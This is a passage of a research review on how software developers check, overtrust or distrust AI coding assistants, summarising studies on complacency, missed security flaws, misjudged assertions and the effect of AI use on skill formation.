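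*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which describes a scale for measuring people's tendency towards complacency, cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use tend to underestimate the possibility of an error.

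High stakes may not be enough to keep people alert. Lifeguards know that someone could die if they miss a problem, but the University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits* describes studies in which they became significantly worse at detecting problems after 10 to 30 minutes of watching, regardless of experience. Because lifeguards watch swimmers rather than a machine, their lapses come from tiredness or boredom, not from trusting automation too much.

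Reviewing code differs from both jobs because a suggestion stays on the screen until the developer deals with it. The work is more similar when a developer spends an afternoon accepting completions that are nearly always right, or approves an agent's permission requests one after another without reviewing them closely.

### Telling the two accounts apart

Developers who check a reliable assistant less are not necessarily complacent, because under the formula less checking is the right choice when the assistant is reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that complacency is generally defined as monitoring less than one should, with failures as a result. To show that developers are complacent, researchers have to work out how much monitoring would have been right.

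*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modeled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The best way was the same however reliable the automation was. After applying the model to data from earlier experiments, the researchers concluded that complacency didn't explain the poor performance of participants whose automation was constantly reliable. These participants monitored the automation less efficiently, as complacent people might, but they became more efficient over time.

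An experiment could directly test the cost-benefit account against complacency by varying the error rate and the stakes together. One group would use an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time and lose 10 cents for each fault they miss. Another would use one that is wrong 1% of the time and lose two dollars for each. The expected loss from accepting a suggestion unchecked is two cents in both groups, so if checks take the same time and effort and are equally effective, the cost-benefit account predicts that both groups will check the same amount, while complacency predicts that the second group will check less.

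The researchers would also have to ask participants how often they thought the assistant was wrong. Someone who believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is 1% has a reason to skip checks, even if it's a mistaken one. An eye tracker would help too, because a complacent developer may open the code, spend three minutes on it and overlook a fault she doesn't expect. She spends as long as a full check takes but is less likely to catch the fault, so d falls.

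The bonus experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues partly addresses this question. Participants responded to the stakes, which counts against the idea that stakes never matter. But they saw a wrong answer at least once in every five mazes, far too often for complacency to fairly explain what they missed. Both explanations may well be right under different conditions. Easier checks should help when developers skip them because of the effort, but when attention lapses, a team needs checks that don't depend on it, such as tests that run automatically.

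### How much time checking takes

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how much time checking takes by recording 21 people at a large organisation solving short programming tasks with the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot. Immediately afterwards, participants watched the recordings and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. On average, they spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

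Most checks were quick, but there were a lot of them. Copilot showed 1,024 suggestions across sessions averaging about 12 minutes, or roughly one every 15 seconds. Participants accepted 34% of them.

Participants in a study by Mozannar and colleagues sometimes accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it, planning to do so later. In 53% of these cases, they verified it immediately afterwards. In the rest, they did something else next, and the study doesn't report how many of those suggestions they never checked. The paper compares postponed checks to a debt that programmers often have to deal with later. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had postponed checking, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

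Postponing a check can be reasonable. Copilot sometimes wrote code one line at a time, and an early line could call a function that Copilot hadn't suggested yet, so participants couldn't judge that line until they saw the later ones. They may also have accepted rough drafts that they meant to edit.

Verifying a postponed suggestion took three seconds on average, or 15 if we include the time spent after acceptance. Even if only 4% of suggestions are wrong and a check finds half of the faults, a 15-second check saves time on average when a missed fault would take more than 12.5 minutes to deal with. Many bugs take longer than that to track down. So for single suggestions, the time a check takes is often a weak excuse for skipping it, although the constant interruptions may be a better one.

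### Misjudging the time that AI saves

Developers can weigh the downsides of a choice sensibly only if they notice them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that developers greatly misjudged how AI affected their speed. In their trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. Developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

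A developer who doesn't notice the time lost to bad suggestions will underestimate L and so check too little. One participant did notice, and reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before undoing all of it. But the trial didn't test whether the developers' optimism affected their checking.

The developers seem to have checked AI code fairly thoroughly. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and 75% said they read every line of AI code. They had good reason to be careful, because their projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. When they could use AI, screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that is about 11 minutes, too little to account for the whole slowdown. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers.

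The 9% measured by Becker and colleagues isn't directly comparable with the 22.4% measured by Mozannar and colleagues. Becker and colleagues studied real tasks that took two hours on average and included a good deal of other work, whereas Copilot interrupted Mozannar's participants every few seconds. Neither figure shows how much time developers spend checking the work of the agents they use now.

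The 19% slowdown is also out of date. METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

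*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimated effect of AI on the original developers' speed as essentially unchanged. In METR's own figures, the estimate went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, although the new result is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the real speedup is probably larger. More developers had become unwilling to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, so the most enthusiastic users may be missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It still warns that developers' own estimates of how much time they save can be quite unreliable.

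### From writing to reviewing

When developers write code by hand, they make some checks as part of writing it. For example, to write the part of a website that updates a user's profile, a developer has to decide how the program will identify who is making the request. If an assistant writes that part, the code already includes a method, and checking it is a separate task that the developer has to think of and make time for.

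*From Preventive to Reactive* documents this change for security. Its researchers interviewed 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The developers tended to think about security when they reviewed code rather than when they specified it. According to the main findings, all 14 left security out of their first prompt, although another passage puts the number at 12. They had just discussed security in the interview, so they can't simply have been unaware of it.

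Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the program accepted any user ID sent with a request without checking who was logged in, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The second asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a way to overload the system with requests. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. Flaws like these don't affect normal use, so if a review misses them, developers may not find out until someone exploits them.

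The study offers some support for both accounts of skipped checks. One developer was happy with the code in the study but said he wouldn't be in "actual job life", and several said they reviewed production code more carefully than experimental code. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which developers check less when little is at stake. Another developer admitted, "I become lazy with AI tools", and said that security had taken "a backseat" in his mind, which sounds more like complacency. The study had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how many of these flaws the developers would have avoided by writing the code themselves.

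### Deadlines and workload

Several developers in *From Preventive to Reactive* described workplaces where pressure to ship quickly discouraged the extra effort that security takes. One complained that executives were pushing AI without understanding its vulnerabilities. A deadline raises c in the formula because three minutes of checking do more harm when they delay a release.

Employers can also lower the L that a developer cares about. In the example with a loss of 3,000 minutes, most of the damage might fall on customers or on the colleagues who repair the system. If the developer bears only a fiftieth of it, her own expected benefit from checking is 1.2 minutes, so skipping a three-minute check saves her time, even though her employer would be much better off if she checked.

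The interviewees' accounts of deadlines are self-reports, and none of the studies described here compared the same developers with and without a deadline. The evidence on workload is broader but ambiguous. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but pull request review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

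Longer review times hardly suggest that reviewers are skipping checks, unless much of that time is spent waiting for a reviewer. Incidents per pull request could have risen because reviewers were overloaded or because each pull request contained more code. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how long reviewers spent on changes of the same size before and after their workload grew.

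Workload may also affect how well developers know their tools. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may stop tracking how reliable a system is and rely on their earlier judgment. Its participants had only one task, classifying ships, so this idea is a conjecture. If it holds for developers, those with the most code to review would be the slowest to notice that an update had made their assistant worse.

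Coding agents make it easy to take on several tasks at once. Some developers in METR's second trial found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. This uses the waiting time well, but the tasks then compete for the developer's attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under those conditions.

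## How often does wrong code get past the developer?

Some researchers measure how often people accept wrong code by planting faults in an assistant's suggestions. Others have people write programs with and without an assistant, then inspect the results. The early experiments were mostly about security, where a program can work normally despite a serious flaw.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early studies that seem to disagree. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those who could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to overestimate how secure their code was. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a linked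 list, a basic way of storing items in order. Codex helped them write working code and increased critical security bugs by at most 10%.

The tasks are a more likely reason for the difference than the model, since both studies used Codex. When a task is about security, one bad choice can make an otherwise working program insecure. In a linked list written in C, many security bugs are memory errors that can also crash the program, so a student who gets the list working may remove some of them along the way. The measures differed too. Sandoval's team looked for bugs on a standard list of the 25 most dangerous kinds, and a few extra bugs barely change a large total. A smaller study by Asare and colleagues also suggests that the task matters. Its 25 participants wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on the harder of two problems, but not on the easier one.

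These studies don't give an overreliance rate because they measured how an assistant affected the finished program, which combines accepted suggestions with code that participants wrote themselves. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) came closer. It examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52%. An answer could count as incorrect because of a mistake in its explanation, so 52% isn't the share of answers whose code failed. When 12 programmers read some of the answers, they overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

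### Three ways to miss a fault

A developer may accept wrong code without checking it. She may also run a check that can't reveal the fault, such as running `np.std(x)` to find out whether `np.std` uses the right formula. Or she may overlook a fault that is visible in the code or output she examines.

Each failure needs a different remedy. A reminder might help a developer who forgot to check, but it won't help one whose tests all pass because none of them covers the fault. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by inspecting only the finished code. They also need to know what participants did before accepting it, and whether those steps could have exposed the fault.

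### Code that works but isn't secure

Mousavi and colleagues hired 44 professional Java developers through the website Freelancer for an experiment. Each developer did one task with Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a different task without AI. Developers could use the web for both tasks, and the researchers said they would evaluate everyone's code for security.

In the connection task, developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server. In the Gmail task, they had to use Google's login system to get permission to count a user's unread messages. Each task had 22 developers with Copilot and 22 without.

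| | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Connection task: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Connection task: average time | 26 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Gmail task: working programs | 10 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Gmail task: average time | 62 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Fully secure programs, both tasks | 0 | 0 |

Copilot doesn't explain all the flaws, because nobody wrote a fully secure program without it either. But it doubled the number of Gmail programs that worked and were insecure, from 10 to 20. This increase matters because teams are much more likely to release an insecure program if it works.

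None of the 44 connection programs checked that the server's certificate, which proves its identity, belonged to the server they meant to reach. An attacker with a certificate for a different server could therefore intercept the traffic. A program with this flaw still connects to the real server, so running it normally doesn't expose the flaw. To find it, a developer would have to read the code with this risk in mind or test it against a server with the wrong certificate.

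The study also gives some evidence that developers didn't check for security. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised it in their prompts to Copilot, although others may have thought about it while reading the code. One of the two asked Copilot to review their working Gmail program. Copilot recommended storing login credentials more safely, but the developer finished the task without making the change.

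After each task, developers rated whether they had solved it securely. They acknowledged that their code was insecure in only three of the 44 ratings for work with Copilot, compared with eight of the 44 for work without it. This resembles Perry's finding that people with an assistant were more overconfident, but the difference could be due to chance. It may also reflect unfinished programs, because twelve developers without Copilot failed to get the Gmail program working and so had another reason to disagree that they had "solved this task securely".

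In other experiments, researchers made the assistant give insecure advice, so they knew what participants had to catch. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), which also tested warnings, 76 freelancers worked on storing passwords, and three of the four groups used a manipulated version of ChatGPT. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports that developers in this experiment often trusted insecure suggestions such as MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, 2023) likewise reports that assistants which attackers had tampered with strongly influenced the security of professional developers' code.

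Bad advice on its own can reveal only overreliance. To measure underreliance too, researchers have to mix right and wrong suggestions.

### Judging a mix of right and wrong

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judge AI-generated assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it isn't. Developers use assertions in tests, so a wrong one can make a test misleading.

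Each participant saw ten short functions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written an assertion about each function's result, and participants had to decide whether the assertion correctly described what the function did. About half of the assertions were wrong.

| | Right assertions | Wrong assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Participant judged it right | 73.9% | 51.0% |
| Participant judged it wrong | 26.1% | 49.0% |

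Participants caught 49.0% of the wrong assertions and recognised 73.9% of the right ones. If we treat judging an assertion right as accepting it, overreliance was therefore 51.0% and underreliance was 26.1%. About 61% of their judgements were correct, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

At these rates, a developer given the 80 right and 20 wrong suggestions from the earlier example would accept about 59 of the right ones and reject 10 of the wrong ones, making 69 correct decisions. Accepting everything would give 80 correct decisions but let all 20 wrong suggestions through. She would reject half of those, but she would also reject about two right suggestions for every wrong one. This assumes that she judges the same way when only one suggestion in five is wrong. In practice, she might well accept more of both kinds.

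Participants found the next assertion especially hard to judge. It belongs to a function that takes two lists, `l1` and `l2`, and returns the values they have in common, sorted and without repeats. The function's result is `ret`.

`assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1 if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])`

Suppose the lists are `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`. The function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion computes its own answer by keeping every value in the first list that is also in the second. It keeps the 1 twice, compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and raises an error. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised that the correct assertion for the same function was right.

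Running the code might not have exposed the mistake. The assertion holds for both examples in the function's description because neither repeats a value in its first list. A developer would have to try a first list with a repeated value to find the mistake.

In the experiment, though, participants mostly missed wrong assertions, even though the faults were visible. The researchers had asked them to judge every assertion and excluded answers that took less than 20 seconds. Participants spent 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they missed one. In both cases, they rated their confidence at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

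Kaufman and Murali then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. They often compared the assertion with the function's description, one condition at a time. They also tried examples that should make the assertion fail, but usually only to confirm a suspicion that it was wrong. Someone who finds the assertion above plausible therefore has little reason to try the list with two 1s.

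The 51% rate doesn't apply to AI-generated code in general. The researchers chose functions for which a model had written at least one wrong assertion, and left out trivial or very long assertions. An assertion is also much shorter than most code that developers review. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who has an assistant write both the code and its tests, because they may not notice wrong tests when they read them.

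### When a failing test points to the fault

Finding a fault and repairing it are different skills. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students in an introductory course described programs in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code in C. When the code was correct, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug. For example, a function meant to return the position of the last zero in a list might return the position after it.

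The students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them when their code failed a test. When the assistant's first reply contained a planted bug, 92% of the students who responded by editing the code got it working before asking the assistant for anything else. The typical edit changed four characters.

This result measures how often beginners repair faulty code after tests have revealed a problem, so it does not show that they would catch nine faults in ten without those tests. If even beginners can usually repair a small bug once a test exposes it, developers may benefit more from help with finding such bugs than with fixing them.

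The model's own mistakes were harder to repair than the planted bugs. When the first reply contained a mistake by the model, 63% of the students who edited the code succeeded. The students' descriptions had often been incomplete or wrong, so the model had solved a different problem. The planted bugs needed only a small, local repair because the platform added them only to code that was otherwise correct. Experiments that rely on planted bugs may therefore overstate how well people deal with wrong code.

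Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 students 14 Python problems, with eight correct chatbot suggestions and six wrong ones. They measured each student's rates of overreliance and underreliance, but report how these rates correlate with other traits rather than the average rates.

Students who relied too much on the chatbot tended to trust it more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44). Pitts and colleagues suggest that trust and uncritical acceptance may reinforce each other. A simpler explanation is that a student who notices none of the six mistakes has no reason to lose trust. Students' trust in AI before the experiment didn't reliably predict overreliance, which supports this explanation, although a study of 50 people could miss a modest link.

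Some of the chatbot's wrong suggestions contained syntax errors, such as a missing parenthesis, which Python reports when someone tries to run the code. A student who accepted one of these probably hadn't run it. Other wrong suggestions had logical errors that might affect only certain inputs, so a student who accepted one may have run the code and seen nothing wrong. A single overreliance rate for all six suggestions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

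People can also miss errors when reading code because they don't understand it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025), 32 beginners succeeded in 32.5% of 160 tasks that tested their understanding of AI-generated functions.

### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments measured both overreliance and underreliance among professional developers judging whole pieces of code from a current model. Khojah and colleagues could have used the faults they planted to measure at least overreliance, but they had told participants that they wouldn't assess anyone's performance.

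The age of the models matters less in studies where researchers plant the faults themselves, but people may miss newer models' errors at a different rate than planted ones. For instance, newer models probably leave out fewer parentheses, so a larger share of their errors may come from misinterpreting the task.

Better models could reduce the amount of wrong code that gets through even if developers became less careful. If 20% of suggestions are wrong and a developer accepts 51% of the wrong ones, she accepts about ten wrong suggestions out of every 100 she sees. If the error rate falls to 4% and she becomes less careful, accepting 80% of the wrong ones, she accepts only about three. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to find out whether developers do become less careful, and Sergeyuk and colleagues found a lack of such studies in their review.

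### Are people more careful when the code matters?

Participants in an experiment know that nobody will use their code, so they may check it less than they would at work. One developer in *From Preventive to Reactive* said his own standards were lower for this reason. Mousavi and colleagues paid developers 100 Australian dollars for completing the study, whether or not their code fully worked, so extra effort on security did not increase their pay.

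Experiments can also make people more careful than usual. Kaufman and Murali asked participants to judge every assertion, and Mousavi and colleagues told developers that security counted. At work, developers may get no such reminder and be busy with other tasks, so we can't assume that overreliance is lower outside the laboratory.

A larger bonus can reduce overreliance, as it did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But a bonus didn't prevent serious mistakes in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). Ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development read an AI's explanations of data analyses without seeing its code. The researchers warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, and offered the three best performers $6 on top of their $8 pay.

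In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In another, the AI's explanation for sudden peaks in sales left out holidays, and most participants missed this even though the task was close to their own work. Virk and Liu had no comparison group without a bonus, so they can't rule out that the bonus helped somewhat. The participants weren't programmers, but their mistakes show that people can overlook a fault even when they know enough to recognise it, have been warned to look for faults and have money at stake.

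Records from real software projects avoid artificial stakes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took pull requests that popular open-source projects had merged in the first half of 2025 and searched for later pull requests that fixed a problem with the original change. An AI model judged whether each candidate was such a fix, and a human check of a sample confirmed 90% of the fixes it identified.

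| | By AI agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Fixed within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same projects, the odds that a change needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). So people with a stake in the code miss mistakes in both human and agent changes, and somewhat more often in agent changes. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of tasks people give to agents.

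These percentages are much lower than the 51% in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, but they are shares of all merged changes, most of which were presumably fine. An overreliance rate is the share of wrong changes that were accepted. Suppose a project merges 100 changes and later has to fix four. If reviewers had rejected another four wrong changes, they accepted four of eight, and their overreliance was 50%. If they had rejected 36, they accepted four of 40, and it was 10%. To calculate overreliance, researchers therefore need to know how many wrong changes reviewers rejected, as well as how many merged changes had to be fixed.

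The records also miss many faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a fix only if it came within 30 days, in a separate pull request that changed at least one of the same files. A flaw like the missing certificate check could go unnoticed for years, so it may not be counted. At least one kind of flaw is less common in agents' code than in people's, however. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or other credentials written directly into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 2.2% of people's.

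Project records can also show where people may not have checked the code at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a recorded review for 71% of agents' pull requests, but in 58% of those cases only other AI agents had taken part. A person therefore left a recorded review on about 30% of all the agents' pull requests, and about a quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent rather than checks of the code. The share that nobody read could be well below the remaining 70%, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without leaving a comment.

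## Does experience protect against overreliance?

Beginners and professionals both accepted faulty code in the experiments described so far, but few of those experiments compared the two groups. Experienced developers ought to have an advantage, since they have seen more code fail. Many people worry that AI will erode that advantage, because developers who leave the coding to an assistant get less practice at the skills needed to check its work.

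Experience includes several kinds of knowledge that could each help in a different way. For example, an assistant might write `np.std(x)`, which divides by n, when the developer needs to divide by n − 1. A developer who knows programming in general can read the line and test it on a small example. One who knows NumPy will remember the default. One who knows the assistant may have noticed that its code often leaves optional settings at their defaults, and so look them up. Someone who has programmed for twenty years can still be new to both NumPy and the assistant.

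### What beginners do differently

For *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) watched 19 students use GitHub Copilot for the first time in April 2022, at the end of an introductory C++ course. The students had 30 minutes to write a program that counts the mines around each square of a Minesweeper board. Thirteen accepted a suggestion at least once and then deleted it without editing it. Prather and colleagues see this as a sign that beginners may accept code without reviewing it carefully.

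Some students moved from one wrong suggestion to the next, accepting, adapting and deleting code without getting closer to a solution. The researchers call this "drifting". One student accepted several suggestions while talking as if Copilot would also check the program, as the course's marking system did.

The deletions don't prove that the students accepted code blindly. A student who accepts a suggestion, reads it in place and then removes it has still checked it, and the more experienced programmers in Mozannar's study also postponed checks. Some of Prather's students typed out a suggestion character by character instead of pressing Tab, perhaps because they were wary of adding code they hadn't written. No experienced programmers did the same task, so we can't tell which of these habits are specific to beginners.

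Accepting a lot of code can also be a beginner's best option. Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026) found that among 27 novices using Copilot, those who followed it more tended to perform better, and those who performed better trusted it more afterwards. They found no link between trust beforehand and how much people followed the tool. If the assistant is usually right, a beginner who can't tell right code from wrong, like developer C earlier, makes more correct decisions by accepting everything.

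*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who do vibe coding, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the code's strengths and flaws. However, some non-developers, but nobody in the other groups, said they never check the code before using it. About 45% of professionals said they always check. The less experienced participants relied more on asking the AI to try again, and found it harder to understand the code when something went wrong.

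Skill may not explain the whole difference. The professionals more often used vibe coding for work, where mistakes have more serious consequences, and they may have felt more pressure to describe themselves as careful. Even so, more than half of them didn't say they checked every time.

In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, researchers' checks varied little with experience, although the less experienced had more confidence in the AI than in themselves. Both results could be right, because nearly all of O'Brien's respondents could presumably program to some extent, while Fawzy's sample included people with no training. Whether people check may therefore depend more on being able to read code than on additional years of practice. Neither survey measured how well anyone checked.

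### How students' trust changes with use

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 students in an advanced software course at the University of California San Diego as they gained experience with Copilot. About half had never used it. In an 80-minute class, their instructor explained how language models produce text, demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its mistakes. The students then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to IDLE, a code editor written in about 23,500 lines of Python.

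| Students' own account of their trust | After the class | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Didn't change | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

The project was much harder than the exercise in class, and more than a third of the students mentioned having to do part of it themselves. One had to find the right file to edit because Copilot couldn't, even with access to the whole code base. Of the students whose trust had risen after the class, 40% said it fell during the project.

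Shah and colleagues report that trust increased on average, but agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance. Students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next because they understood how it behaved rose much more, from an average of 2.59 before the class to 3.58 after it. After little more than an hour, they felt they had learned how Copilot behaved, but nobody tested whether they could predict its mistakes.

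The researchers advise teachers to set AI-assisted tasks of varying difficulty, including some in large code bases, and to make sure students can still read, debug and test code without AI. Hard tasks expose students to the tool's failures, and debugging skills help students recognise them. The researchers also recommend explaining how the models work and demonstrating useful features. Learning about features was a common reason for increased trust, but a student can trust a tool more without getting better at judging its code.

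UC San Diego's *How Can Computer Science Educators Teach Students to Calibrate Trust* can't show that this teaching improves calibration, because the study had no comparison group and didn't measure which code students accepted. The researchers planned to repeat it with 200 students.

### Experts' mistakes

The programmers Kaufman and Murali tested were mostly professionals, and they missed about half of the wrong assertions. The Java developers who wrote insecure programs in the study by Mousavi and colleagues were all professionals. Neither study included a group of beginners, who might have done worse. But Virk and Liu cite earlier research in which both novices and experts found it hard to detect errors in AI-generated code.

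Experts may miss some errors because of how they read code. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025), beginners tend to work out a program from its individual lines, while experienced developers more often start from the overall structure and recognise familiar patterns. Reading for patterns is fast and should help experts notice when code takes the wrong approach. It is less useful for checking a line like the flawed call to `plt.hist`, which follows a familiar pattern but contains one wrong number.

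Seniority and knowledge of the programming language can also affect acceptance in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues point out that early-career developers in the Google study by Brown and colleagues accepted more suggestions than senior ones. In the same study, developers who knew the programming language well also accepted more. Both patterns suggest that a senior developer working in an unfamiliar language would accept fewer suggestions. These are acceptance rates, so they don't show who accepted more wrong code.

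Developers with some experience can also reject help they should have used. *How customization supports developer engagement* (Fraser, Deng and Thai, 2025) describes a study at the University of California, Berkeley, published as part of DORA's 2025 report. Researchers tracked the eyes of student developers with one to five years of Python experience. One short task involved an unfamiliar library, and the other required them to work out what a cryptic function did. Participants gave the AI chat nearly 19% of their visual attention during mechanical work, such as writing routine code, but less than 1% when they had to interpret code. While interpreting code, they often ignored accurate suggestions that would have saved time.

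Fraser and colleagues regard the ignored suggestions as a sign of friction, which developers could reduce by adjusting the assistant's settings. Harlan and Fadden (2026), in *The new AI literacy*, interpret the same data more flatteringly: "experienced developers know when to turn it off". Rejecting correct code is underreliance by the usual definition, but a student who wants to understand a function may be right to work it out alone. Neither account reports how many people participated or how many accurate suggestions they ignored, so the study is weak evidence for either view.

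### Does confidence in AI reduce scrutiny?

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers from many professions, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Participants reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task.

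People who seldom check AI output have little reason to lose confidence in it, so their lack of scrutiny could be a cause of their trust rather than a result of it.

A third possibility is that the task affects both confidence and checking. Suppose people check 30% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, no matter how confident they are. Suppose also that they are confident in the AI on 80 of 100 easy tasks and 20 of 100 hard ones.

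| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Tasks checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in the AI | 80 | 20 | 24 + 16 = 40 of 100 |
| Not confident in the AI | 20 | 80 | 6 + 64 = 70 of 100 |

In this example, people check far less often when they are confident, even though confidence has no effect on checking. Lee and colleagues accounted for the type of task and several personal traits, which reduces the problem, but two tasks of the same type can still differ greatly in difficulty.

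Self-reports are also hard to interpret, because people who consider themselves skilled may remember being more careful than they were. To test whether confidence in an assistant reduces checking, researchers could overstate the assistant's accuracy to a random half of participants, then compare how often each group checks the same suggestions.

### Does using AI weaken the skills that checking needs?

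Some students already limit their use of AI because they fear becoming dependent on it. One told Harlan and Fadden's team about asking the AI for hints instead of full answers, and another had gone back to writing simple loops by hand.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on how AI affects learning. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Both groups received short explanations of Trio with examples and could search the web. Shen and Tamkin don't list Trio's official documentation as a separate resource, but participants could presumably find it by searching.

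Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ran alongside other functions, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, they took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The AI company Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the study through its fellowship programme, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The difference given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

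The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin suggest that solving these errors taught the group without AI to debug Trio code. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't control how many errors each person ran into.

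Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
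| Asked questions at first, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Half of the people in the table learned about as much as the group without AI, or more. They all tried to understand Trio, whether or not the AI wrote their code. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores. Those who handed the checking to the AI were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were already struggling.

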